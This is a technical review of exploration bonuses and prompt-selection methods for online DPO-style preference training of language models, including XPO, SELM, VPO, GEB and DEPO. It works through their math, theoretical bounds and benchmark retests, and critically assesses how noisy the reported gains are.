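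Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with passive online DPO and with SEA on AlpacaEval 2. Its judge is separate from the simulated rater that provided the training labels, which avoids one weakness of the Google DeepMind experiment. The table gives length-adjusted win rates at the end of training, with the number of training labels in brackets.

| Model | Passive online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
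| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

On all three models, AERO had a higher win rate than passive online DPO while using at most about half as many labels. Its advantage over SEA was clear only on Qwen. On the other two models, it had about the same win rate as SEA with fewer labels.

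The saving at a fixed win rate is harder to estimate. On Qwen, AERO reached a win rate of 13.6 per cent with 6,800 labels, more than passive online DPO achieved with 64,000. This suggests a saving of over ninefold. On the smaller Llama model, however, passive online DPO reached 10.2 per cent with 38,400 labels before its score fell. AERO was slightly below 10.2 per cent with 5,700 labels and above it with 16,900, which suggests a saving of between two- and sevenfold. These intermediate scores come from single runs, and differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance.

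AERO also benefits from its ensemble's labels. The policy trains on these as well as the simulated rater's, so it has more training pairs than the number of labels listed in the table. To check whether the choice of prompts mattered, Singhal and colleagues ran a version that sent the same share of prompts to the rater but picked them at random. Over three runs on the smaller Llama model, AERO had a higher average win rate than this version at every number of labels they compared.

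This result supports using disagreement to choose prompts. But the random version still used the ensemble to choose pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the step that differs between Asghari and colleagues' two online variants. Also, the simulated rater always gave the same answer to the same question. Singhal and colleagues leave tests with noisy or human feedback for future work.

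## How does an exploration bonus change what the model generates?

Unlike a selection rule, an exploration bonus changes the training objective. It trains the policy to give more probability to responses it has not yet produced, so the next samples should include more new responses.

Three groups independently published nearly the same bonus within a week in May 2024. Xie and colleagues introduced XPO (exploratory preference optimization), *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SELM, and *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPO. All three add one term to the DPO loss.

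### Optimism as part of the fit

An optimistic learner assumes the most favorable reward function that still fits the labels and chooses its policy accordingly. The policy gets a high reward if that estimate is right, and otherwise the new labels correct the estimate.

Zhao and colleagues' optimistic algorithm relies on a bonus that is hard to compute for a large neural network. Mei and colleagues avoid measuring uncertainty at all. They choose the reward function r that minimises

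label loss(r) − α × V(r).

The label loss is the usual negative log probability that r assigns to the raters' choices. V(r) is the best policy's average reward minus its KL penalty, calculated as if r were the true reward function. The weight α sets how much accuracy on the labels the learner will give up for a reward function with a higher V(r). A 1982 method in control theory biased its estimates in the same way.

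With the formula as it stands, adding 100 points to every reward raises V by 100 without changing the label loss. Mei and colleagues prevent this with a calibration distribution, a fixed source of responses whose average reward must be zero. A reward function can then produce a high V only by scoring some responses well above the calibration responses. Zhang and colleagues get the same effect by measuring each reward relative to that of a response from the reference model.

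### The one-line change to DPO

DPO has no separate reward function, but its policy contains one implicitly. For the best policy π under a reward function r,

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + V(r),

where π₀ is the reference model. This is the formula behind DPO, with V(r) in place of β log Z, which equals it. V(r) is the same for every response to a prompt, so averaging both sides over the calibration responses, whose rewards average zero, gives

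V(r) = −β × average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over calibration responses.

The reference model is fixed, so the only way to raise V(r) is to lower the policy's log-probability on the calibration responses. With β = 0.1, halving the probability of each one raises V(r) by 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07.

Xie and colleagues reach the same result by treating β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the policy's internal reward model. In each round, XPO draws one response from the current policy and a second, ỹ, from the reference model, and a rater compares them. The next policy minimises

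α × Σ log π(ỹ) − Σ log σ( β log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − β log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)) ),

where y₊ is the response that the rater preferred and y₋ the one that the rater rejected. The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss over all labels so far. The first is the bonus, and it covers every response that the reference model has supplied.

The new term is optimistic even though it only makes existing responses less likely. The DPO loss depends on differences between responses that raters have compared, so the policy can lower the probability of all of them together without fitting the labels any worse. That probability moves to responses outside the comparisons, which now have higher rewards than the familiar ones under the internal reward model.

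### An example with three responses

Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.60, B 0.39 and C 0.01, and β is 0.1. Raters have compared only A with B, and the labels put A ahead by 0.1 points. Nothing is known about C. To keep the example small, let A be worth 0.5 and B 0.4, and let the learner consider three possible rewards for C. Each leads to a different best policy:

| Assumed reward of C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Sum of log-probabilities for six As and four Bs |
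|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.807 | 0.193 | 0.0001 | −7.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.796 | 0.190 | 0.013 | −8.0 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.064 | 0.666 | −18.8 |

In every row, A is about 4.2 times as likely as B, so the three policies have the same DPO loss. Ordinary training would probably end near the policy in the middle row, because no label moves C far from its starting probability.

Suppose the reference model has supplied ten responses so far, six As and four Bs. The last column adds up their log-probabilities under each policy. XPO minimises α times this sum plus the DPO loss, so any positive α leads to the bottom row, and the probability of C rises from about 1 per cent to 67 per cent. This happens even though the bonus has no term for C, because it lowers the probabilities of A and B in the same proportion and the probabilities of all three must sum to 1.

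About two-thirds of the next comparisons will therefore include C. If C is worth 1, the policy is already the best one. If C is worth 0, raters will usually prefer A. If α is 0.01, the bonus gives the bottom row an advantage of 0.11 over the top row. One label preferring A to C lowers the bottom row by 0.50 relative to the top row, which is enough for XPO to drop C.

That label could also be bad luck, since raters would pick A over C 38 per cent of the time even if C were the better response. With the bonus, each further A or B from the reference model adds about 0.011 to the bottom row's advantage, so XPO would try C again after roughly 35 more rounds. If raters keep rejecting C, the gaps between trials grow longer. A learner without the bonus would have to wait for C to turn up by chance, which happens about once in 11,000 samples from the policy under the top row.

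### How SELM and VPO differ from XPO

The three papers write the bonus with different signs. Zhang and colleagues maximise their objective, so the bonus has a minus sign, while the other two groups minimise theirs, so it has a plus sign. In all three online methods, the bonus lowers the log-probability of some set of responses. What differs is which responses these are:

| Method | Objective | Bonus as written | Responses that the bonus makes less likely |
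|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Minimise | + α Σ log π(ỹ) | Those drawn from the original reference model |
| SELM | Maximise | − α × average of log π(y) | Those drawn from the latest model |
| VPO, online | Minimise | + αβ × average of log π(y) | Those from the calibration distribution |

SELM starts from an existing dataset with two ranked responses to each prompt. The latest model writes a third, a ranking model orders all three, and the best and worst form the training pair. The bonus lowers the probability of the response that the latest model wrote. When that response ranks first, the bonus works against the DPO loss, which raises the response's probability relative to that of the worst one.

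After each iteration, SELM replaces the reference model with the newly trained model. Comparing the policy with the reference then measures only the changes made in the current iteration, so the policy can drift further from the original model than it could in XPO with the same β.

Zhang and colleagues argue that plain DPO shifts probability toward unseen responses indiscriminately, and that their bonus makes the shift more selective. They write the bonus's gradient as an average over responses from the current policy, with each response weighted by exp(−r̂(y)/β), where r̂ is the policy's internal reward. A sampled response is therefore pushed down harder when its internal reward is lower. But this weight equals π₀(y)/π(y), the response's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Multiplying it by how often the policy writes the response leaves π₀(y),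 so the total downward push on a response's log-probability depends on how often the reference model writes it.

VPO leaves the choice of calibration distribution open. If it is the reference model, the bonus is essentially the same as XPO's. In their online language-model experiments, Mei and colleagues instead used the responses that had lost comparisons. This avoids lowering the probability of responses that raters liked, but it makes the bonus overlap with the DPO loss, which already lowers the probability of rejected responses relative to preferred ones. It also departs from their theory, which assumes a distribution fixed in advance, because the set of rejected responses depends on what the policy generates.

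VPO also has an offline version, which reverses the sign of the bonus. Offline training collects no new labels that could correct an overestimated reward, so the learner should be pessimistic and favour reward functions that predict lower rewards. Reversing the sign raises the probability of the calibration responses. Mei and colleagues tested this version on multiple-choice science questions, using known correct answers as the calibration responses. DPO's accuracy fell sharply after about 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady.

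### What XPO guarantees

In the two-response example where online DPO typically takes 259 rounds to get an informative label, XPO finds the best policy in one round. After a comparison between two mediocre responses, both candidate policies have the same DPO loss. The bonus breaks the tie in favour of the best policy because that policy gives the mediocre response a log-probability of about −19, compared with almost 0 for the reference model.

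The general theorem bounds how far XPO's policy falls short of the best one after T rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most a constant times

(M + R) × exp(2R) × √( C × log(NT/δ) × (log T)² / T ).

Here R is the largest possible reward, N is the number of candidate policies, and C is coverability, which measures how well an ideal source of responses could cover all the candidates. The policy's internal reward, β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), must stay between −M and M for every response and every candidate.

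Ignoring the logarithms, halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels. The bound contains no factor of exp(1/β), so XPO avoids online DPO's exponential wait in the two-response example. Xie and colleagues also prove that online DPO can fail with any reference model, not just a poorly chosen one. Given the reference model and a small enough β, they can construct a problem with K responses in which online DPO makes no progress for K/2 rounds, even though coverability stays bounded.

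The factor exp(2R) is only about 7.4 when rewards span one point, but it is 22,000 when they span five. The shortfall shrinks with the square root of T, so the number of labels needed grows with the square of this factor, which is about 5 × 10⁸ for a five-point span. Xie and colleagues regard this as a feature of the Bradley-Terry model that affects all such guarantees. Under this model, raters would choose a response that is 4 points better 98.2 per cent of the time and one that is 5 points better 99.3 per cent of the time, so it takes many labels to tell these cases apart.

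The theorem also assumes that the best policy is among the candidates and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. The second response in each pair must come from a suitable source, such as the fixed reference model. The guarantee applies to the best policy produced across all the rounds, which a developer would have to identify with separate validation data.

Updating a language model after every label would be slow, so the version that Xie and colleagues published in 2025 adds a guarantee for large batches. A developer can halve the shortfall by doubling both the number of updates and the number of labels per batch. This still quadruples the total number of labels.

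The corresponding results for the other two methods are weaker. Mei and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and their regret bound grows with √T but includes a factor of exp(2B + B/β), where B limits the size of the weights. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 160,000. Zhang and colleagues adapt XPO's proof to a version of SELM that is closer to XPO than the one they tested. Their bound has no explicit 1/β, but it grows exponentially with the largest value of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). This value must be large for the policy to make a rare response common, so poor coverage still weakens the guarantee.

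### The optimisation problem that remains

XPO's theorem assumes that the learner finds the policy with the lowest total loss. In the three-response example, the learner can do this by comparing three rows of a table. A language model has billions of weights, and training can only follow the slope of the loss from the current weights, which may not lead to that policy.

For simple policies whose log-probabilities depend on a weighted sum of features, the DPO loss is convex, so it has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. With the bonus added, the loss is no longer convex. Xie and colleagues expect optimization to become harder as β approaches zero, which is also where exploration matters most, and they leave the analysis to future work. They point out that the loss is still differentiable, unlike those of most earlier optimistic algorithms, so ordinary training methods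 can be used.

The three-response example shows one way the difficulty could arise. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and training keeps the ratio of A to B at the value implied by the labels. The bonus then pushes C's score up in proportion to C's current probability. This push is fifty times weaker in the middle row, where C has a probability of 0.013, than in the bottom row. If C started with a probability of one in a million, the bonus would hardly change its score, even though the policy with the lowest loss might give C most of the probability. In a real model, generalisation from similar, more common responses may help a rare response become more probable.

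The opposite problem appears once C becomes common. Until raters judge C, the labels do not stop the bonus from pushing C's probability toward 1. The limit M in the theorem addresses this. In experiments, Xie and colleagues limited log(π(y)/π₀(y)) in the bonus term to between −500 and 500 to keep training stable.

### The original experiments

All three groups compared their method with iterative DPO, which is the same procedure without the bonus. They trained models with seven or eight billion parameters for three iterations, using labels from other AI models. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after the third iteration.

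| Method | Starting model | Iterative DPO | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on example responses | 27.33% | 29.35% |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B | 22.19% | 24.25% |
| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.17% | 34.67% |
| VPO | Zephyr-7B | 22.19% | 22.15% |

XPO also scored higher on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, at 27.2 against 24.9. However, Xie and colleagues warn that repeating the training with a different random seed can change win rates on these two benchmarks by 3 to 4 points. Both of XPO's gains are smaller than that, and each method had only one full training run. In the 2025 version of the paper, Xie and colleagues leave out the experiments and describe their focus as purely theoretical.

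The scores for each iteration are consistent with exploration lowering performance at first and improving it later. XPO scored slightly below iterative DPO on both benchmarks after one iteration, but above it on both after two. On school mathematics problems, iterative DPO fell from 77.8 per cent after the first iteration to 72.9 per cent after the third, while XPO fell only from 76.6 to 76.0. These differences could also be partly due to chance.

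Other researchers had trained a model from the same starting point using the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt, whereas XPO used only two responses. Their model scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7 per cent) but lower on Arena-Hard (23.1). XPO therefore roughly matched it with a quarter of the generated responses, although iterative DPO without a bonus also beat the eight-response model on Arena-Hard.

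Xie and colleagues tested a different version of XPO from the one in their theorem. Both responses in each pair came from the current policy, which they warn can prevent adequate exploration when β is small. The bonus applied to the responses in the preference data, not to draws from the reference model. Its weight was 0.00001 in the first iteration, half that in the second and zero in the third, which made the third iteration ordinary DPO. Any benefit from the bonus must therefore have come from what the first two iterations changed, such as the responses available for labelling.

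The bonus was also small compared with the DPO loss. With a weight of 0.00001 and log ratios limited to 500, it could change the loss by at most 0.005 per response, whereas the DPO loss for a pair starts at 0.69. A small term can still matter where the labels don't constrain the policy, as in the three-response example, but a weight this small makes large changes in a few training steps less likely.

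Zhang and colleagues report that SELM improved AlpacaEval 2 scores by 16.2 points for Zephyr and 11.8 for Llama. These gains are much larger than those in the table because they are measured from the starting models. Iterative DPO alone gained 14.2 and 10.3 points, so the bonus accounts for about 2.1 and 1.5. On Zephyr, SELM was level with or slightly behind iterative DPO for the first two iterations and ahead only after the third. On Llama, iterative DPO did best after its second iteration, at 33.9 per cent, and SELM's lead over that score is 0.8 points.

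The Llama result is also hard to attribute to the bonus because the bonus had a weight of only 0.0001. When Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on Zephyr, SELM behaved much like iterative DPO at 0.0001, and a large weight made it too optimistic to be effective. They used 0.001 for Zephyr. The most effective weight may well differ between models, but they did not report the same test on Llama.

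VPO shows no clear gain over iterative DPO on Zephyr. Mei and colleagues took their iterative DPO scores from the SELM experiments and ran VPO in a similar setup. VPO's best score, 22.53 per cent, came after the first iteration and was only 0.3 points above iterative DPO's best. They tried two ways of ranking responses for VPO and reported the better checkpoint, which gives VPO a small advantage.

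The reported results were more favourable when a small model learned to summarise Reddit posts and received new labels throughout training. VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's but ended higher, and the larger of two bonus weights did better in direct comparisons. The model that provided the labels was also used to measure progress during training. Averaged over 50 runs of a simulation with ten possible responses, a well-chosen bonus raised regret slightly for the first 100 rounds but lowered it in the long run.

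One of Zhang and colleagues' measurements shows directly whether the bonus moved probability to different responses, which benchmark scores do not. They took prompts not used in training and, for each, two responses from the dataset, mostly written by other models. After one iteration, SELM generally gave both the better and the worse response a higher probability, relative to the reference model, than iterative DPO did. One would expect this if the bonus moves probability from the model's own usual responses to other plausible text, including worse text.

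## Do the bonuses favour uncertain responses, and do they hold up in retests?

XPO, SELM and VPO favour reward functions under which the best policy would do very well, which is meant to make little-explored responses more attractive. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li prove that the textbook version of this idea has no effect on the policy with the usual KL penalty and discourages exploration with several other penalties. They propose a replacement, GEB, and compare it with the three earlier methods.

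### When a bonus counts as optimistic

Let B be the bonus, a quantity that training tries to raise. The derivative ∂B/∂π(y) measures how strongly the bonus pushes up the policy's probability of a response y. Li, Oh and Li call a bonus optimistic if this push gets weaker the more often earlier policies sampled the response:

∂/∂πₛ(y) [ ∂B/∂π(y) ] < 0,

where πₛ combines all the policies used so far. Nobody can calculate πₛ directly for a series of language models, so they usually put the reference model π₀ in its place.

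### Why the textbook bonus cancels out

The textbook bonus is V(r), the value that the best policy would have if r were the true reward function. It has the closed form

V(r) = β log Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

DPO expresses the reward through the policy, as r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Then exp(r(y)/β) is simply π(y)/π₀(y), and the reference model cancels:

V = β log Σ π₀(y) × π(y)/π₀(y) = β log Σ π(y) = β log 1 = 0.

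Every policy therefore earns a bonus of zero, so training has the same solutions as it would without a bonus (Li, Oh and Li, Lemma 3.1).

In the earlier example with three responses, the bonus is the same whether C is worth 0 or 1, because DPO's formula measures every reward relative to V. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, β is 0.1, and A and B are worth 0.5 and 0.4. V is 0.47 if C is worth 0 and 0.58 if C is worth 1, so the bonus would favour the higher value of C if it used these rewards directly. But if C is worth 1, DPO's formula subtracts 0.58 from each reward. The policy's internal rewards are then −0.08 for A, −0.18 for B and 0.42 for C, and V recalculated from them is zero. If C is worth 0, the formula subtracts 0.47 instead, and the recalculated V is again zero.

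The labels don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so the textbook objective has no solution until something else sets that level. The substitution sets it to the value at which the bonus disappears.

### Penalties that pull the policy back

Some researchers replace the KL penalty with another measure of distance from the reference model. Let u = π(y)/π₀(y) be the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. After the same substitution, and leaving out constants, the textbook bonus is a function of u averaged over the reference model's responses, and the function depends on the penalty.

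The average of u is always 1, because the policy's probabilities add up to one. A function that bends downward, such as √u or log u, therefore has its highest average when u is the same for every response. Since u is the same for every response only when the policy equals the reference model, such a bonus rewards the policy for not moving away from the reference model.

Suppose the reference model gives a common response a probability of 0.99 and a rare one 0.01, and the policy raises the rare one to 0.10:

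| Penalty | Function averaged | Policy equal to the reference model | Rare response raised to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL | u | 1 | 1 |
| Hellinger distance | √u | 1 | 0.976 |
| Forward KL (the two policies swapped) | log u | 0 | −0.071 |
| Chi-squared | u² | 1 | 1.818 |

With forward KL, the textbook bonus is XPO's bonus with the opposite sign, so it raises the log-probability of the reference model's responses, whereas XPO's bonus lowers it.

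The last row contradicts part of the theory. Li, Oh and Li extend their theorem to a wider family of penalties, which they say includes chi-squared. In the proof, they find the policy at which the bonus stops changing and treat it as the maximum. For chi-squared it is the minimum, because u² curves upward, so the bonus would push the policy away from the reference model.

They also trained Mistral and Llama with the textbook bonus. With the Hellinger distance, the bonus lowered the win rate from 72.7 to 71.5 per cent on Mistral and from 71.1 to 68.2 per cent on Llama. With forward KL, it lowered the win rate by 3.6 points on Mistral but raised it by 0.6 points on Llama. The pull toward the reference model seems to do some harm in practice, though the win rate rose in one of the four comparisons.

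### How far the objection reaches

None of the three earlier methods uses the textbook bonus unchanged. SELM (Zhang and colleagues) and VPO (Cen, Mei and colleagues) fix the level of the rewards before replacing them with DPO's formula, so the replacement can't remove the bonus. In the example, with the reference model used for calibration, V is 0.014 if C is worth 0 and 0.114 if C is worth 1. The higher estimate of C now earns a larger bonus, and it still does after the replacement.

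The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this into its definition of VPO, which measures a reward function's value as the best possible improvement over the calibration policy. Adding a constant to every reward raises the values of the best policy and the calibration policy equally, so the improvement stays the same.

XPO's guarantee also survives, because Xie and colleagues prove it for the objective they actually minimise. Their proof splits a policy's shortfall into two parts:

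shortfall = β × average of [log π(ỹ) − log π\*(ỹ)] + (average reward error on the policy's own responses − average reward error on ỹ).

Here ỹ is a response from the reference model, π\* is the best policy, and the reward error is β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) minus the true reward. The bonus reduces the first part by lowering log π(ỹ), and the DPO loss controls the second. If C's true reward is 1, a policy computed as if its reward were 0 falls short by 0.110, of which 0.100 comes from the part that the bonus targets.

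Li, Oh and Li concede that the bonuses used in practice have been effective, credit this to "various approximations and adaptations", and show that all three fit their own framework. XPO's bonus, for example, passes their test for optimism. It pushes π(y) down with strength π₀(y)/π(y), which is greater for responses the reference model gives more often.

A narrower objection remains. The three derivations depend on the KL penalty and do not carry over to other penalties. VPO's online experiments also used rejected responses for calibration, and their average reward is not guaranteed to be zero. The lemma is a good reason to fix the level of the rewards before adding V to a DPO loss, but it does not show that XPO, SELM or VPO fails to explore.

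### Is a rare response an uncertain one?

Replacing πₛ with the reference model makes the test for optimism easy to apply, but it changes what the test measures, because the reference model's probabilities stay the same however many labels arrive. Suppose XPO's policy gives C a probability of 0.67, and raters judge it in about 67 of the next 100 comparisons. C will then be well explored, but π₀(C) will still be 0.01, so a bonus based on π₀ will treat it as unexplored. In XPO, only the growing weight of labels in the DPO loss can counteract this. Updating the reference model during training, which Li, Oh and Li allow, would help.

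For long texts, probability is also a poor guide to novelty. If a typical text of 200 tokens has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁷, a typical one of 400 tokens from the same model has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁴. Ranking responses by rarity would put the longer one far ahead even if it only repeated a familiar answer in more words. An odd wording of a common argument is also rare, but a reward model trained on the common wording may already score the odd one accurately.

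Most very rare texts are gibberish, and there is little to learn about them. GPT-4 scored the trained models' responses from 0 (fully coherent) to 3 (complete nonsense). Under the KL penalty, the average was 1.24 for plain DPO and between 1.08 and 1.32 for the three versions of GEB, so GEB's bonus evidently did not fill the output with nonsense. But the value of a rare, coherent response is not necessarily uncertain, and estimating that uncertainty requires some record of what raters have judged.

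### How GEB changes the bonus

GEB calculates the textbook bonus with a reward modified to offset the pull of the penalty. The modification enters through a function u, and the designer now chooses how u depends on the policy's probability. If u depends only on π(y), it must fall as π(y) rises and stay above a threshold, which is 1 for the KL penalty.

The simplest choice for KL is u = 2 − π(y), which is above 1 for any probability below 1. The bonus is then the average of u over the reference model's responses. Dropping the constant 2 gives a training loss of

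DPO loss + κ × average of π(y) over the reference model's responses,

where κ is the weight of the bonus. XPO has log π(y) where this has π(y). In the three-response example, the average of π(y) is 0.56 if the policy assumes that C is worth 0 and 0.19 if it assumes that C is worth 1. All the policies fit the labels equally well, so GEB picks the second, as XPO does. The other two versions use 1/π(y) and arctanh(1 − π(y)), which also fall as π(y) rises.

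The choice between π(y) and its logarithm matters for long texts. At a probability of 10⁻⁶⁷, the penalty based on π(y) and its gradient are practically zero for any ordinary κ, so a working implementation has to rescale the probabilities, for instance by averaging over tokens. Li, Oh and Li recommend choosing κ by the size of the bonus relative to the main loss. Results were stable when this ratio was between a hundredth and a millionth. Larger bonuses disrupted training, and smaller ones made it behave like plain DPO.

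They also tested a case in which the mechanism should matter most, with 1,000 possible actions and the best one rare in the reference policy. Over 5,000 updates of 64 samples each, plain DPO never sampled the best action and settled on a worse one, while all three versions of GEB found the best action. Each action is a single choice with its own adjustable weight, so the experiment avoids the problem of tiny text probabilities.

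With language models, Li, Oh and Li apply the bonus only to responses that lost their comparison, as in VPO's online experiments. They argue that this preserves optimism because rejected responses lie in low-probability regions. But the bonus lowers the probability of the responses it covers, so if rejected responses were rare, it would steer the policy away from rare responses. In their tests under the KL penalty, covering only rejected responses raised the first version's win rate from 79.8 to 81.0 per cent and the other versions' win rates by less than half a percentage point. Some of GEB's benefit may therefore come from penalising rejected responses more heavily than the DPO loss already does, rather than from exploration.

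### The retest of SELM, XPO and VPO

Li, Oh and Li trained two models for three iterations each and changed only the bonus. A reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, supplied the labels and later judged the results on held-out prompts, with 64 responses per prompt. The win rate is how often it preferred a trained model's responses to those of the starting model. These are the results under the KL penalty, with the average reward in brackets:

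| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 73.11% (0.805) | 78.42% (0.748) |
| SELM | 74.19% (0.813) | 77.56% (0.753) |
| XPO | 72.40% (0.812) | 79.71% (0.749) |
| VPO | 71.61% (0.797) | 78.57% (0.743) |
| GEB, version with the highest win rate | 74.98% (0.808) | 81.00% (0.754) |

No earlier bonus beat plain DPO's win rate on both models. On Llama, SELM was 1.1 points ahead of plain DPO, while XPO was 0.7 behind and VPO 1.5 behind. On Mistral, SELM was 0.9 points behind, while XPO was 1.3 ahead and VPO 0.2 ahead. The ranking also depends on the measure. On Llama, XPO had a lower win rate than plain DPO but a higher average reward, and SELM and XPO both had a higher average reward than the GEB version with the best win rate.

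The win rate of plain DPO varied by chance across five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points on Mistral and 0.9 on Llama. If the other methods vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points on Mistral and 1.2 on Llama. The gaps between plain DPO and the earlier bonuses are all about this size or smaller. Xie and colleagues had warned that scores on chat benchmarks, which use other prompts and judges, can differ by 3 to 4 points between seeds. The retest therefore does not show that the earlier bonuses help, but it is too noisy to rule out a benefit of a point or two.

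The case for GEB over plain DPO is stronger, because Li, Oh and Li repeated those runs as well. On Mistral, the three versions of GEB averaged 79.6 to 80.6 per cent, against 77.5 for plain DPO. On Llama, they averaged 73.9 to 74.6, against 72.9. Across both models and three penalties, 13 of the 18 comparisons with DPO had a p-value below 0.05, when chance would produce about one. However, the reported GEB runs use the best-performing of several values of κ, a setting that plain DPO does not have. Li, Oh and Li did not repeat the SELM, XPO or VPO runs, and GEB's leads over the best of those, 0.8 points on Llama and 1.3 on Mistral, could be due to chance.

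The same reward model was used to train and evaluate the policies, so a method that exploited its quirks would also have scored well. The gains were less consistent on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 was the judge. The Llama model trained with plain DPO won 25.7 per cent of comparisons there, and the three GEB versions won 28.3, 26.1 and 24.9. The version that scored lowest had the highest win rate on Llama in the main test. On 500 mathematics problems, the GEB versions scored 69.2, 68.4 and 71.0 per cent, against 67.6 for DPO, which means they solved 4 to 17 more problems.

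### Did the responses become more varied?

In the last iteration, policies trained with GEB's bonus sampled more responses that had a low probability under the reference model than policies trained with plain DPO did. The bonus is designed to have this effect, but low probability alone doesn't show whether the responses contained new ideas or only new wording.

A standard measure of variety is distinct-n, the number of different sequences of n words in a set of texts divided by the total number of such sequences. It hardly changed:

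| Method | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Sequences of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.0189 | 0.2700 | 0.6349 | 0.8418 |
| GEB with 2 − π | 0.0192 | 0.2694 | 0.6323 | 0.8420 |
| GEB with 1/π | 0.0191 | 0.2738 | 0.6401 | 0.8448 |
| GEB with arctanh | 0.0192 | 0.2730 | 0.6391 | 0.8447 |

The largest relative gain in distinct-n for pairs or longer sequences is 1.4 per cent. The version based on 2 − π, which did best on Mistral and on AlpacaEval 2, used slightly less varied pairs and triples than plain DPO, so more varied wording cannot explain its higher scores. Its content may still be more varied, because distinct-n would not detect a change of strategy expressed in ordinary phrases.

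### A bonus built from past comparisons

Zhang, Tang and colleagues introduced DEPO in May 2026 in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The method keeps a record of what raters have compared. They argue that earlier bonuses depend on averages over the current policy's responses, and that the labels collected so far cover too few of those responses to estimate the averages well. A few misleading labels may then cause the policy to almost stop producing a promising kind of response. This criticism applies more to POPO, a method from 2025, than to XPO, whose bonus averages over the reference model's responses. POPO's bonus is the average probability, according to the policy's internal rewards, that a new response would beat one from a comparison policy.

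DEPO describes each response by features from a frozen copy of the starting model. It averages the model's last internal layer over the response's tokens and compresses the result to 512 numbers. If z is the difference between the features of two responses, their uncertainty b is the measure that Das and colleagues used to decide which pairs to send to raters, multiplied by a scaling factor γ. DEPO leaves the choice of pairs alone and adds b to the training objective. In theory, its bonus is the average of

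σ( β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β log(π(y′)/π₀(y′)) + b ),

which is the highest plausible probability that a new response y beats a comparison response y′. Pairs unlike any that raters have judged have a large b.

Calculating this average exactly would require fresh samples at every update, so the practical version uses only responses already drawn and keeps only the term for y′. In the formula above, that term has a minus sign, so training lowers the probability of responses it has already seen. The sigmoid σ is flatter far from zero, so at the start of training, when the log ratio is zero, a large b weakens this effect. An uncertain response then loses probability more slowly than a familiar one, as Zhang, Tang and colleagues intend. But their printed training objective has a plus sign, possibly a misprint, which would make responses already drawn more likely, with the largest increase for familiar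 ones.

Another difficulty is that b is usually small. DEPO sets γ so that b is about 0.02 for a typical comparison. Training cannot change b, because the features come from a frozen model, so b affects the policy only by altering the slope of the sigmoid. Adding 0.02 changes that slope by at most about 2 per cent. The effect would be larger for a pair ten times as uncertain as usual, but for most pairs the bonus must behave almost as it would without b.

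The theory does not show a clear benefit from the record of past comparisons either. Zhang, Tang and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and bound the exploration part of the regret by a multiple of d√T in the worst case. When the comparisons cover every direction in feature space at least to a degree c (they write γ), they give a second bound whose main term grows like √(dT/c). This bound can improve on the first only in logarithmic factors, although they present it as an improvement. They assume that z has a length of at most 1, and a squared length of 1 spread over d directions leaves at most 1/d for the least covered one. So c is at most 1/d, and the main term of the second bound grows at least as fast as d√T.

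### What DEPO's experiments found

Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for three iterations with labels from another reward model, and included XPO, which gives a second retest. AlpacaEval 2 has a separate judge, while the training reward model judged the other two columns:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Held-out training prompts | AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 91.2 ± 0.5 |
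| XPO | 38.2 ± 0.7 | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 91.6 ± 0.4 |
| POPO | 40.1 ± 0.7 | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 92.4 ± 0.7 |
| DEPO | 41.6 ± 0.6 | 74.1 ± 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 |

XPO leads plain DPO by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, close to its 2.0-point lead in the original experiment. This is the best evidence so far that XPO's bonus has a small but real effect on that benchmark. With the training reward model as judge, XPO leads by only 0.4 points in either column, which is consistent with the mixed results in the GEB retest.

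DEPO had the highest win rate in all three columns, but it beat POPO, the fairest comparison for testing the effect of adding b, by between 0.4 and 1.4 points. The weight of the bonus also needs careful tuning. Doubling it lowered the win rates in the last two columns to 72.4 and 89.6 per cent, both below plain DPO's.

The DEPO paper measured how evenly the collected comparisons spread over the 512 feature directions, to check whether DEPO made them more varied. It reports that the effective number of directions, as a share of the total, rose from 0.73 with plain DPO to 0.81 with DEPO, while the share of variation in the ten largest directions fell from 69 to 59 per cent. These figures are incompatible under the definitions given. If ten directions hold 59 per cent of the variation, the effective number can be at most 29 out of 512, a share of less than 0.06. Until this discrepancy is resolved,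 the figures are weak evidence that DEPO explores more widely.

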